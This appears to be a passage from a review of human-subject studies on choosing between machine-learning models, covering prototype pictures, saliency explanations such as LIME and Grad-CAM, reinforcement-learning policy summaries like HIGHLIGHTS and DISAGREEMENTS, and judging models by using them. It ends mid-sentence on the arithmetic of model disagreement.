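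Some of the nine wrong answers may have come from careful reading. Dresses and tops belong to different groups in the main question. If c uses the same prototype for both, as one of the coarse checkpoints does, it fails the test that participants had just learned from the second example, and a strict reader would reject it and choose b. Checkpoint c could still be best after fine-tuning on a few labels, because the benefit of needing fewer labels may outweigh the errors on dresses, but participants had no way to compare the two.

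### What the error plot was good for

The error plot shows the same curve whichever grouping the question describes, and it contains no information about garments. To choose c from it, a participant would have to work out that broader groups need less detail, that a higher error might therefore be acceptable, and that c's error is about right. Most people would assume that a lower error is better, so they might naturally choose b.

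Peng and colleagues published only the survey for VQ-VIB-C prototypes, so the wording for the other groups is unknown. If the error-plot survey also told participants to look for the fewest representations, they had none to count.

The comparison therefore shows that prototypes are better than a display that omits the relevant information and leads many people to the wrong answer, but not that pictures are the best way to give people that information. A sentence saying that a model treats T-shirts, pullovers, coats and shirts as one category might work just as well. Software could write such sentences by recording which types of garment in the labelled training data the model assigns to each prototype. If people who read the sentences did as well as those who saw pictures, the benefit would come from knowing what the model merges, and the decoder would be unnecessary.

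Another useful comparison would be to show participants only the number of prototypes in each model. The rule participants were taught refers to that number, so some may have relied on the number more than on what the pictures show.

### Whether people read the pictures or counted them

Peng and colleagues anticipated this worry and argue that no simple counting rule explains all three answers. Participants who always picked the most detailed model would have done badly on the everyday question. Those who always picked the model with the fewest prototypes that still outnumbered the categories would have done badly on the mixed question, which has three categories, like the everyday question, but needs the most detailed model.

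The table supports this argument for at least nine of the 20 people. Eleven were right on the everyday question and 18 on the mixed one, so at least nine were right on both (own calculation). They chose c for one set of three categories and b for another, which nobody could do by comparing the number of pictures with the number of categories.

People who saw VQ-VIB-C prototypes did change their choice to suit the grouping. Guessing between b and c could explain the 11 out of 20 on the three-group question, but it would also have split the answers to the mixed question, where 18 of the 20 chose b. Participants may have had only those two options to choose between for three groups, because checkpoint d has only one picture and obviously can't separate them, and a could perhaps be dismissed for looking unfinished.

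They could have done so without checking which garments share a prototype, though. Someone would get all three questions right by picking a display with a moderate number of pictures when the categories sound familiar, and the display with the most pictures when there are many categories or they seem strange. The introduction may have encouraged this habit by presenting a similar everyday grouping as the typical case.

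Testing people on a familiar-sounding grouping that requires a detailed model would help to distinguish these explanations. One might be clothes for warm and cold weather, which would separate T-shirts from pullovers. People who read the pictures should choose the detailed model, while people who go by familiarity should choose the coarser one. The worked example that separates T-shirts from pullovers is close to such a question, but participants saw its answer before they responded.

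Participants' reasons for their choices might also have helped, but the printed survey has only multiple-choice questions, so there is no record of them. The survey also has no separate attention check, although participants had to mark an answer in each worked example and were asked to continue only if they were confident that they understood.

### What remains untested

No participant received the model they chose. Peng and colleagues scored each choice as right or wrong and did not report the average accuracy that a group's choices would have produced after fine-tuning. That average depends heavily on which wrong options people picked. Checkpoint d can reach at most 40% accuracy, the same as always answering "top". Choosing b loses much less accuracy than choosing d, and almost none when there are many labels.

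This also leaves open whether people choose better than an automatic method. Suppose that, with two labelled photographs per group, 55% of users pick a model that is 80% accurate. For the average over all users to match the 73% from selection on held-back labels, the other users' models must average at least 64% (own calculation). This comparison is rough, because the automatic method chose from many checkpoints and the participants chose from four.

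The experiment also used very simple images. Each photograph shows one garment in shades of grey, and even an average of several garments is usually recognisable as clothing. Peng and colleagues say that decoding prototypes is harder for CIFAR100, but they did not test people on that data set. They also did not test people on iNaturalist, where one coarse checkpoint uses a photograph of a bird in its nest to represent animals in general.

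Peng and colleagues introduce their method with the example of a child who picks a coarse model to tell red birds from yellow ones. That model might have merged birds by shape instead of colour, and they acknowledge that future work must verify that representations match the concepts people want. A real set of candidates might contain no suitable model, but the survey gave participants no way to say so.

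Every participant whose survey is known learned the rule before choosing, so the study gives no estimate of how well people would do with pictures alone. An untaught person might well assume that more pictures mean a better model, and so choose b on all three questions. The 55% probably shows how well people with a few minutes of training answer a question very like their practice material.

### Replications and later work

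Searches by title and author found no replication of the clothing experiment. Some of the original researchers continued to study how much detail suits people, but with other aims.

*An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI* (Sanneman, Tucker and Shah, 2024) studied explanations that group related features of a problem. Its experiments with people linked the complexity of these explanations to the workload of reading them, and their informativeness to how well people understood. This supports the idea of a tradeoff between detail and simplicity. However, the paper is about how detailed an explanation should be, and how well participants understand an explanation is a different outcome from the quality of the model they choose.

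Peng, Bobu and colleagues (2024), in *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction*, instead used a language model to determine which aspects of a situation matter to the user. The model can ask the user a question when it is uncertain. They tested the method in simulations, in a user study and on a robot that moves objects. Users don't have to compare pictures of several finished models, so the results don't show whether people can do that.

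Tucker's 2024 doctoral thesis, *Using Principles from Cognitive Science to Analyze and Guide Language-Related Neural Networks*, presents work on artificial agents that develop ways of communicating and on how language models represent sentence structure. Its abstract does not mention the clothing experiment.

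## Choosing between two models from explanations of their predictions

Several years before the clothing study, researchers asked people to choose between trained models by looking at explanations of single predictions instead of prototypes. Participants typically see the same document or photograph twice, with the parts that most influenced each model's prediction highlighted, and say which model is better. Random guessing between two models is right half the time. One model is better for everyone, so participants don't have to match a model to a task as they did in the clothing study.

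### Two classifiers of writing about religion

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained two classifiers to distinguish online discussion posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. The first was trained on the unedited posts, including their headers. The word "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those came from the atheism group, so the classifier used it as evidence of atheism. For the second classifier, the researchers removed many such words before training. They then collected 819 web pages on each subject to test both classifiers on text from outside the discussion groups.

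| Training data | Accuracy on held-back posts | Accuracy on new web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original posts | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned posts | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Anyone choosing by the usual test score would have picked the first classifier, which did little better than chance on the web pages.

The explanations came from LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), a method that the same paper introduced. To explain the prediction for a document $x$, LIME deletes random sets of words and records the classifier's output $f(z)$ for each shortened version $z$. It then fits a simple model $g$, which gives each word a weight and adds up the weights of the words that remain. The fit makes this sum as small as possible:

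$$\sum_z \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z)\big)^2$$

The factor $\pi_x(z)$ is larger for versions closer to the original document. In this experiment, at most six words may have a weight. Ribeiro and colleagues compared LIME with a greedy method that deletes the most influential word, then the next, until the prediction changes or it has deleted six words.

Each participant saw only six documents, which the researchers chose at random in some settings and with a procedure called submodular pick in others. Submodular pick looks for a set of documents whose explanations contain words with the highest total importance, counting each word once. The importance of word $j$ is $I_j=\sqrt{\sum_i W_{ij}}$, where $W_{ij}$ is the size of the word's weight in the explanation of document $i$. Suppose "God" has an importance of 3, "Posting" 2 and "Bible" 1. A document explained by "God" and "Posting" covers 5.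 A second document with the same two words adds nothing, while one explained by "Bible" adds 1. Finding the best set is computationally hard, so the procedure adds whichever document contributes most at each step, which guarantees at least 63% of the best possible coverage.

The experiment combined two explanation methods with two ways of selecting documents, which made four settings. Each setting had 100 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The workers knew the basics of religion but weren't machine-learning experts. They saw both classifiers' explanations side by side, with the text of the documents, and said which classifier they thought would do better in the real world.

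Ribeiro and colleagues report that people chose well in all four settings. LIME beat the greedy method with either way of selecting documents, and submodular pick beat random selection by a wide margin. Most participants said they decided by noticing that one classifier used words more related to the subject.

Because all four settings included explanations, the experiment can't measure how much explanations help. That would take a group who saw only the documents and the classifiers' answers. Ribeiro and colleagues note that the wrong classifier scores higher on the test set, but their participants never saw the scores. They also cite an earlier study whose participants looked at many mistakes on the same collection of posts without noticing the problems with those posts. This suggests that people without explanations would have done worse, although that study had a different purpose.

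The pair of classifiers also made the task easier than it might be in practice. The researchers made the better one by removing words that didn't generalise, many of which look irrelevant to religion. Participants who preferred relevant-looking words were therefore very likely to be right.

Ribeiro and colleagues also ran a simulation in which a program chose between two classifiers. They added ten artificial features, which work like extra words, to reviews of books and DVDs. In the training and validation data, each feature appeared in 10% of the reviews of one class and 20% of the other, so it looked informative. In the test data, it appeared in 10% of both and was useless. They kept training pairs of classifiers until they found a pair with validation accuracies within 0.1% of each other but test accuracies at least 5% apart.

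The program received the explanations of a few validation reviews and marked every artificial feature in them as untrustworthy. It then counted how many of each classifier's predictions on the whole validation set were untrustworthy because of those features, and chose the classifier with fewer. Across 800 runs, the program chose the better classifier more often with LIME than with the greedy method. Submodular pick helped most when the program received only a few explanations.

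This program flags every artificial feature it receives and never flags a genuine word. It also checks hundreds of predictions, whereas a crowd worker relies on an overall impression of six documents. The simulation therefore tests whether the explanations contain enough information to identify the better classifier. People need that information to choose well, but they may still choose badly when they have it.

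### Ratings of two image networks

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) made a similar comparison with photographs, using two networks that recognise objects, VGG-16 and AlexNet. On a standard set of photographs, VGG-16 scored 79.09 out of 100 and AlexNet scored 69.20. The researchers used only photographs that both networks had classified correctly, so participants couldn't choose by comparing answers. They asked 54 Mechanical Turk workers to rate the networks on a scale from +2, if VGG-16 seemed clearly more reliable, to −2, if AlexNet did.

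Participants saw one of two kinds of saliency map. Guided backpropagation starts from the network's score for an object and works backwards to the pixels that affect it, which produces fine outlines. Grad-CAM finds broader regions. A late layer of the network produces a set of grids $A^k$, each recording where some pattern occurs in the photograph. Grad-CAM weights each grid by how strongly the score $y^c$ for object $c$ responds to it, averaged over the grid's $Z$ cells:

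$$\alpha_k^c=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

It then adds up the weighted grids and keeps only the positive values, which gives a coarse map of 14 by 14 cells in these networks. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies this map by the guided-backpropagation picture, so the fine outlines remain only in the regions that matter for the object.

The mean rating was 1.00 with guided backpropagation and 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM, so on average people favoured VGG-16, the more accurate network. But the mean doesn't show what share of people favoured it. A mean of 1.00 would result if everyone rated VGG-16 slightly more reliable, but also if three quarters rated it clearly more reliable and one quarter rated AlexNet clearly more reliable.

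People may also have preferred VGG-16's pictures for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. In a separate test, Selvaraju and colleagues showed 43 workers saliency maps for photographs containing two kinds of object and asked which object each map was for. The workers were right 44% of the time with guided backpropagation, which is worse than guessing, and 61% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM. Guided backpropagation thus gave people almost no information about which object the network was responding to, yet the same method produced most of VGG-16's advantage in the ratings. The photographs in the two tests differed, so this comparison is only suggestive.

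In 2018, Julius Adebayo and others found that randomizing the weights in a network's upper layers barely changes the pictures that guided backpropagation produces. These pictures therefore can't reveal much about how well training set those weights. VGG-16 and AlexNet have different architectures, which could make one network's pictures look sharper regardless of its accuracy. Guided Grad-CAM partly shares this problem because it uses the guided-backpropagation picture.

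A second measure offers some support for Guided Grad-CAM. Selvaraju, Das and colleagues (2016), in a shorter paper also called *Grad-CAM*, covered patches of each photograph and measured how much the network's score changed. Agreement between these changes and the saliency maps was 0.168 for guided backpropagation and 0.261 for Guided Grad-CAM, where 1 would mean that both ranked the patches identically. The method with the higher rating was therefore also more faithful to the network. But both values are low, and comparing two methods can't establish that faithfulness caused the higher rating.

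### Two text classifiers with the same architecture

One way to rule out differences in style is to compare two networks with the same architecture but different training. *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2019) did this with two pairs of networks. One pair sorted Amazon reviews into positive and negative. The better network went through the training data eight times and the worse one once. The other pair sorted scientific abstracts into computer science, mathematics and physics, and the worse network had learned each subject from a single narrow topic, such as quantum physics. The better and worse networks had F1 scores (an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1) of 0.90 and 0.81 for the reviews, and 0.94 and 0.85 for the abstracts.

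Each question showed one text that both networks had put in the same class, with up to three highlighted fragments for each network. Participants said which network was more reasonable and whether they were confident. A correct answer scored 1 if confident and 0.5 if not, a wrong answer scored -1 if confident and -0.5 if not, and "no preference" scored 0. Three Mechanical Turk workers answered each question about the reviews. One graduate or postgraduate student answered each question about the abstracts, so some of these participants may have known machine learning.

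The researchers tested nine highlighting methods, including two baselines that highlighted words or phrases at random. The table gives average scores for seven of the nine. Layer-wise relevance propagation and DeepLIFT trace a network's output back through its layers to the words that produced it.

| Highlighting method | Reviews | Abstracts, both networks right | Abstracts, both networks wrong |
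|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.02 | −0.05 | −0.17 |
| Random phrases | 0.02 | −0.16 | −0.07 |
| LIME | −0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Grad-CAM, adapted to text | 0.07 | −0.04 | −0.01 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation, phrases | −0.07 | 0.24 | −0.01 |
| DeepLIFT, phrases | 0.06 | 0.22 | −0.10 |
| Decision trees | −0.05 | −0.22 | −0.03 |

On the reviews, the best method did not differ significantly from random highlighting. Agreement among the workers was about 0.05, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the abstracts, two methods helped modestly when both networks were right. If every participant had answered confidently, a score of 0.24 would mean that 62% of answers were correct (own calculation).

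Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni noticed that when two explanations were about equally relevant, people preferred the one with more highlighted fragments. This may have hurt the decision-tree method, which usually highlighted fewer fragments for the better network. Some participants also marked down fragments that ran across the end of a sentence. So how an explanation looks can sway people even when the two networks have the same architecture.

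LIME scored poorly here, unlike in the religion experiment. Participants there saw six documents at once, in some settings chosen for coverage, while here they judged one text at a time. The difference between the two networks was also less obvious, because a network that stops training early is worse in general but needn't rely on any word as plainly irrelevant as "Posting".

LIME did very well on another task in the same study, in which people saw only the highlighted words and guessed which class the network had predicted. It averaged 0.69 on the reviews, against 0.06 for random words. LIME evidently finds words clearly connected to the predicted class. If it does this for the worse network too, both networks will look reasonable, and participants will have little basis for choosing between them.

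### A question-answering model that looks sensible

In *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021) tested directly whether the result depends on which models people compare. They used models that answer a question by marking a few words in a Wikipedia passage. The good model was a version of BERT, a language model from 2018. Its F1 score, which here measures how well its answers overlap with the correct ones, was 0.79. The medium model was a smaller version that scored about 0.20 lower. The researchers trained the poor model to mark the first place in the passage where the last word of the question occurs, and it scored 0.17.

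They compared two ways of finding the words that mattered. The gradient method measures how much the output $F$ would change if each part of the input changed slightly. This can miss an important word if the output has already levelled off. Integrated gradients deals with the problem by adding up the changes along a path from a neutral input $x'$ to the real input $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

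The 48 participants, again from Mechanical Turk, each judged 30 examples, for a total of 1,440 judgments. In each example, they saw the words that two models had relied on and chose the model they thought would perform better.

| Models compared | Choice accuracy, gradients | Choice accuracy, integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Good and poor | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Good and medium | 0.85 | 0.52 |

Against the poor model, both methods worked, and the difference between them wasn't significant. Against the medium model, people who saw integrated gradients did about as well as guessing, while those who saw ordinary gradients still did well. A researcher who had run only the first comparison might have recommended integrated gradients.

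The number of judgments makes these results look more precise than they are. If the participants were spread evenly over the four combinations of models and methods, each accuracy comes from 12 people. The researchers tested for significance using averages per question, which ignores differences in ability between participants. The gap of 33 percentage points would probably still be significant in a test that accounted for them. If individual accuracies had a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error of the difference would be about 8 points (own calculation).

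Participants also described how the worse model would fail. When they compared the good and medium models using integrated gradients, they complained in about half of their comments that the highlighted words were irrelevant. With ordinary gradients, they did so in only about 15%, and in half they just said that one model was right and the other wrong. This suggests that some people were checking whether the highlights contained the answer to the question. That method works only if the highlights reveal the answer, and it takes little understanding of how a model works.

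### Belief bias

González and colleagues attribute the difference between the two comparisons to belief bias, psychologists' term for judging an argument by whether it is believable instead of by its logic. For example, the argument "All birds are animals, and no animals can fly, so no birds can fly" is valid, although its second premise is false. People reject it more often than the same argument about cats, where the conclusion is true. In a test of explanations, people show belief bias when they judge a model by whether it agrees with their own expectations.

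Any reader of the passage can see that the poor model's highlights make no sense as an answer. The medium model usually highlights something plausible, so participants have to look more closely. González and colleagues argue that the earlier experiments by Ribeiro and colleagues and by Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni also used one model that clearly departed from human expectations. This is true of the religion classifiers but not of the Amazon review networks, since people couldn't tell which of those was worse.

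Relying on prior beliefs to choose a model can be reasonable. Someone who distrusts "Posting" as evidence of atheism is using knowledge that the classifier lacks, which is a good reason to involve people. But prior beliefs can also lead people to choose a weak model that uses sensible-looking words over a strong one that uses odd-looking words. González and colleagues suggest that integrated gradients may represent the models' reasoning more faithfully and that experts might make better use of it. If so, non-experts made worse choices with the more faithful explanations.

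Belief bias also explains why their participants performed so differently in a forward-prediction experiment. Here, 123 people predicted the answers of the good or the poor model and saw the model's answer after each attempt. Without explanations, people shown the poor model gave the correct answer to the question 48% of the time and the model's answer only 16%. They kept answering the question themselves and did not discover the simple rule. With gradients, people predicted the poor model's answer 69% of the time.

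The experiment also used passages with an added sentence designed to distract the models. The next table shows how often people predicted the model's answer, both excluding and including each person's first 15 attempts, which the researchers treated as training.

| Model and passages | Gradients, after training | Integrated gradients, after training | Gradients, all attempts | Integrated gradients, all attempts |
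|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, ordinary | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Good, distracting | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Poor, ordinary | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| Poor, distracting | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.36 |

After training, integrated gradients is slightly better for the good model and ordinary gradients is better for the poor one. González and colleagues take this reversal as further evidence that the choice of model affects which explanation method works better. But when all attempts are counted, ordinary gradients leads in every row. The researchers set the cut-off at 15 attempts after noticing that accuracy rose at about that point, and this removes 15 of each person's 35 answers. The full data support a simpler conclusion, that people need more practice to use integrated gradients. The reversal in prediction is therefore weaker evidence than the fall from 0.95 to 0.52 in model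 choice.

### When people can see the difference

A bigger gap in performance doesn't reliably make the better model easier to spot. People chose well between the religion classifiers, which differed by about 12 percentage points on the web pages, but people shown integrated gradients were guessing between the good and medium question-answering models, which differed by about 20 points. These measures aren't strictly comparable, but the kind of fault seems to matter more than its size. Both the religion classifier and the poor question-answering model had a fault that a person could recognise from the highlighted words without knowing any machine learning.

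The best level of detail for the clothing checkpoints depends on the task and the number of labels, so none of them has a fault of this sort. Readers also couldn't tell from highlights on a single photograph which garments share a prototype.

The accuracies in these experiments come from a few pairs of models from 2016 to 2021, and there is no good reason to expect the same figures for current language models. Some of the methods don't transfer either. Gradients require access to a model's internal workings, which companies often withhold for their strongest systems. LIME needs only outputs, but it explains a score for a class, while a chatbot writes whole paragraphs. The difficulty with the medium model is likely to persist. Two modern models can both give fluent, plausible answers but differ in how often they are right, so people can't choose well just by rejecting the one that looks strange.

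## Choosing between systems after watching or using them

People can also choose between systems by watching what the systems do or by using each one for a while. A program that drives a car or plays a game can produce hours of behaviour, so somebody has to decide which minutes people see. Most research on this concerns agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns which ones bring more reward. The agent's policy is the rule it has learned for choosing an action in each situation.

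### Clips of the moments that matter

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, introduced an algorithm that summarises a policy as a few short video clips. It uses the agent's Q-values, where $Q(s,a)$ is the agent's estimate of the total reward that will follow if it takes action $a$ in situation $s$. A situation is important if the choice of action makes a big difference:

$$I(s)=\max_a Q(s,a)-\min_a Q(s,a)$$

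The algorithm runs the agent in simulation and keeps a fixed number of the highest-scoring situations, each with a few steps before and after it. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV avoids repeatedly showing the same kind of situation. It compares each new situation with the most similar one already in the summary and replaces the old one only if the new one is more important.

Suppose a game character beside a road can move in four directions, with Q-values of 8, 8, 7 and 1, and the last move leads under a car. The importance of this state is the best value minus the worst, which is 7. Some researchers subtract the second-best action's value instead, which gives 0 here because two moves are equally good. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) subtracts the second-best value for the game Pacman,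 where some of the nine actions are redundant and always have low Q-values.

Both versions rely on the agent's own estimates. An agent that can't detect an approaching car may assign similar values to every move just before a collision, so its summary could omit the moment that best reveals its weakness.

Amir and Amir found that people judged agents' capabilities better from HIGHLIGHTS summaries than from baseline summaries, and better still from the more varied clips. Septon and colleagues found a smaller benefit when they asked people to work out which rewards an agent prioritised. Among 159 people who judged Pacman agents, those who watched HIGHLIGHTS videos did better than those who watched randomly sampled moments, but the difference wasn't significant among 127 people who judged driving agents.

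Bar charts helped more than the choice of clips. Septon and colleagues trained agents with a separate Q-value for each type of reward, and the charts showed how much of each type the agent expected. One driving agent earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. Only 26% of the people who saw HIGHLIGHTS videos recognised that it put speed first, no better than guessing among the three possible answers. Among people who saw bar charts for the same selected moments, 55% recognised it. But the charts nearly state the answer, and Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the charts may have suited the task too well.

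### Showing where two agents disagree

HIGHLIGHTS is particularly weak for comparing agents because it summarises each one separately. Two good agents are likely to have the same important situations, such as a narrow escape, and to take the same best action in them. Their summaries then look alike even if the agents behave differently elsewhere. If the summaries show different situations, viewers don't learn how each agent would have acted in the other's situations.

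Amitai and Amir (2022), in *I Don't Think So*, designed an algorithm called DISAGREEMENTS to deal with this. It runs one agent, the Leader, and checks at every step which action the other, the Disagreer, would choose. When their choices differ, the algorithm runs the Disagreer for a few steps, records what happens, then returns to the point of disagreement and continues with the Leader until the next one. Afterwards the agents swap roles, because the Leader determines which situations come up.

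This produces far too many disagreements to show, and some hardly matter. Two drivers may overtake a lorry on different sides and end up in the same place. The algorithm therefore ranks disagreements by how far apart the agents end up. It rescales each agent's Q-values to run from 0 to 1, and defines the value $V$ of a situation as the sum of the two agents' estimates. If the agents reach situations $s_L$ and $s_D$ after the same number of steps, the importance of their disagreement is

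$$|V(s_L)-V(s_D)|$$

Suppose the agents rate the Leader's final position at 0.8 and 0.7, and the Disagreer's at 0.3 and 0.2. The importance is $1.5-0.5=1$. But if each agent rates its own final position at 0.8 and the other's at 0.3, both sums are 1.1 and the importance is 0. The ranking therefore favours disagreements where both agents rate the same final position higher, and it can discard disagreements that arise because the agents have different priorities. This should make it better at revealing differences in skill than in priorities.

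The two user studies fit this expectation. The first used Frogger, a game in which a frog crosses a busy road and then a river. The best agent scored 110,000 points on average, one that perceived cars poorly scored 55,000, and one with half the training scored 50,000. Amitai and Amir asked 74 people from Mechanical Turk to pick the better agent in each of the three pairs. One group saw a HIGHLIGHTS video of each agent, and the other saw two DISAGREEMENTS videos, one with each agent as Leader. Every video contained five clips.

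The HIGHLIGHTS group struggled even when one agent scored twice as much as the other. Some people rejected the best agent as indecisive, apparently because of a single clip in which the frog hopped back and forth between logs. The DISAGREEMENTS group did significantly better on all three pairs, including the two weaker agents, whose scores differed by only a tenth. The groups were about equally confident. In a separate check, HIGHLIGHTS helped people compare Frogger agents that differed substantially in skill, so its failure here applies to agents that can all play reasonably well.

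Unlike HIGHLIGHTS, DISAGREEMENTS also shows both agents on the screen at once, starting from the same situation. The study can't separate the benefit of this shared view from the benefit of selecting disagreements. A third group that watched both agents start from the same randomly chosen situations could have helped separate the two.

In the second study, 45 people compared agents that drove on a motorway and said which showed more of a given trait. The agents had been rewarded in training for different behaviour, such as keeping a distance from other cars or staying in the right-hand lane. Each person used both DISAGREEMENTS and HIGHLIGHTS summaries. Participants did significantly better with DISAGREEMENTS for only one pair of agents ($p=0.014$), mainly because of a single question. By coincidence, every HIGHLIGHTS clip of the agent trained to keep its distance showed it in the right-hand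 lane, which was the other agent's trait.

With only five clips, DISAGREEMENTS could also give a misleading impression of an agent's habits. In its clips of another pair, the agent trained to keep clear of the car ahead happened to have an empty lane, so it drove fast and looked less careful than it was. Participants' success rate on that question was lower with DISAGREEMENTS than with HIGHLIGHTS, though not significantly ($p=0.187$). Most participants found the two methods equally helpful.

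### Identifying an agent's goal

Selected clips are one of several ways to convey what an agent is trying to do. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) compared four explanation methods using the game Ms. Pacman in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*. They trained one agent to eat dots, one to eat energy pills and ghosts, one to survive, and one to lose a life as fast as possible. Each of 100 people from Prolific answered four questions per method. For each question, they saw a moment from the game with an explanation of one agent's decision, and chose which of the four goals they thought the agent had. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

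The last two columns of the table count answers that people marked "confident" or "very confident" (own calculation from the printed results).

| What people saw | Correct | Confident answers | Correct when confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar moment during training | 53.0% | 68% | 57% |
| Text and chart of the rewards the agent expects over 40 steps | 34.9% | 45% | 37% |
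| Sentence stating the agent's next action | 28.7% | 55% | 28% |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 47% | 24% |

The video was the only method that clearly helped with every goal. With it, 44 people got at least three of their four answers right, compared with 5 to 9 for the other methods. About 5 would do so by guessing (own calculation). Even so, people who saw videos of the dot-eating agent more often said it was after energy pills and ghosts. Moving around a maze to eat things looks much the same for either goal.

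The expected-reward display came second mostly because of the agent that tried to die. It was the only agent with negative rewards, so people could identify it from the sign of the numbers, and they got it right 50.5% of the time. On the other three goals, their accuracy was close to chance. With saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for all four goals.

Higher confidence went with higher accuracy only for the video, where accuracy rose from 31% for "unconfident" answers to 60% for "very confident" ones. With the sentence about the next action, very confident people were right 21% of the time. They also rated their understanding of that explanation at 3.50 out of 5, almost the same as 3.56 for the video, although the video nearly doubled their accuracy.

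These results probably understate what people can learn from behaviour. Participants judged one moment at a time and never compared the agents, and some said the instructions confused them. The study also didn't include the simplest alternative, a longer video of the agent playing the game. Such a video might have worked better than all four methods, since the best of them was the one that showed behaviour.

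### Summaries in words

A written summary can cover more behaviour than anyone would want to watch. *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) recorded in text what an agent could see and what it did at each step of 50 runs, then had a language model describe the patterns. The agents had to find a key and unlock a door in a small grid. One that could see far ahead succeeded in 93% of runs, a short-sighted one in 77%, and one that acted at random in none.

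A study of 192 people from Prolific compared these descriptions with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV videos. Participants first watched two minutes of one agent's behaviour and then judged both kinds of summary, and 75.5% thought the text was better for understanding the agent. In a second task, each participant received only one kind of summary and had to say which of three 20-second videos showed the agent it described. Both groups beat guessing, and despite the preference for text, the difference between them was not significant for any of the three agents ($p$ between 0.31 and 0.41). The study could have missed a moderate difference, so it doesn't establish that the two formats are equally good.

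Six graduate students who work on reinforcement learning checked the written points. They agreed with most of the points, giving an average score of 0.82 out of 1, but couldn't confirm a few, such as a claim that one agent often checks for walls.

More seriously, the published description of the far-sighted agent includes the inference that the agent has "a limited perception range" and has to move closer to detect distant objects. The description of the short-sighted agent also emphasises its reliance on what is immediately in view, so the two descriptions are similar on the point that distinguishes the agents. The language model was given each agent's records separately, so written descriptions can fail in the same way as separate HIGHLIGHTS videos. Asking it to compare the two sets of records might reveal the difference, but Admoni and colleagues did not test this.

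### Judging models by using them

People who use a system get feedback on their own task, which a selected clip can't give them. In *What Lies Beneath?* (Mohanty, Lim and Luther, 2025), 252 people from Prolific tried to identify soldiers in photographs from the American Civil War. Each person searched for eight portraits in turn and received a ranked list of similar faces for each. Each search used a face-recognition model from either 2017 or 2021, chosen at random. The newer model found 76% of the correct matches in the researchers' own tests, against 54% for the older one. It also returned an average of about 20 results per search, compared with 378 for the older one.

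After each search, participants said whether the model was the same as in the previous one. They were right 48.9% of the time. They reported a change in 57% of answers when the model had changed and in 62% when it had not (own calculation from the accuracy figures), so they could not tell when the model changed. The website showed them the number of results for both searches, which was an excellent clue, but it had no significant effect on their answers. They relied mainly on how accurate each search had seemed.

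People gave the newer model higher ratings, 34 against 18 on a scale from −100 to 100. They could judge quality to some extent from using the models, but not well enough to tell which of two particular searches used the better one. One reason may be that nearly every search used a different portrait, so a poor list of results could mean either that the model was poor or that the collection had no other photograph of that soldier.

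At the end, participants chose either "Model A" or "Model B" for future work. The website had assigned these labels according to each participant's guesses about when the model changed. Since the guesses were no better than chance, each label usually covered a mixture of both real models, so the choice can't be scored as right or wrong. Participants' choices mostly matched their own ratings of accuracy.

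Mohanty and colleagues also ran a two-week diary study with ten regular users of a real photo-identification site, who could switch between the two models' results for the same photograph. They preferred the newer model for 54 photographs, the older one for 27, and both for the other 19. Using the same photograph made the models easier to compare, but the labels "old" and "new" may have influenced the users. In explaining their choices, some said the older model was slower, although both took equally long. Some disliked scrolling through hundreds of faces, while others enjoyed the chance of an unexpected find. These users wanted different things from a search, which a study that assumed one correct choice for everyone would miss.

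### What data scientists looked at

Experts usually choose with information that the participants in these studies did not have. In *Model LineUpper*, Narkar, Zhang and colleagues (2021) watched 14 data scientists choose among 16 models that predicted whether a loan was high-grade. Software had generated the models by combining four learning algorithms with four ways of optimising them. The data scientists thought aloud as they worked, and the researchers changed the requirements between scenarios. In one scenario a loan officer wanted the model's reasoning to make sense, and in another an executive wanted fewer loans to people likely to default.

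The tool offered three views. The first was a table of accuracy and other test scores. The second showed how much weight each model gave to facts such as an applicant's credit score. The third compared two models by plotting each loan as a dot, with each axis showing one model's estimated probability that the loan was high-grade. Loans on which the models disagreed appeared in two of the four corners, and each dot's colour showed whether the loan was actually high-grade.

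Most participants first narrowed the models down to a few and then used the weights to choose among them, favouring models that relied on facts a loan officer would consider relevant. Non-experts similarly preferred models that relied on sensible-looking words, but the data scientists also had test scores, which made this preference less likely to lead them to a bad model. They also looked at the kinds of mistake each model made and how confident its predictions were. For the executive who feared defaults, the number of bad loans a model would approve mattered more than its overall accuracy.

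Lay participants rarely see test scores, types of error or model confidence. Researchers have a good reason to withhold the scores, since anyone who sees them can often pick the better model without an explanation. But the other two could be put in words that require no training to understand, such as "this program would approve 30 bad loans in every 1,000." Narkar and colleagues did not score anyone's choice, so their study describes how experts choose but doesn't measure how well they do it. Most of the data scientists said that in their own work they usually compare models on performance alone, because preparing anything more takes too long.

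### What contrast adds

For models that give one answer per input, simple arithmetic explains why disagreements are so informative. When two models give the same answer, they are both right or both wrong, so any difference in their accuracy comes from the inputs on which they disagree. If they disagree on a share $d$ of inputs, and are right on shares $r_1$ and $r_2$ of those, then

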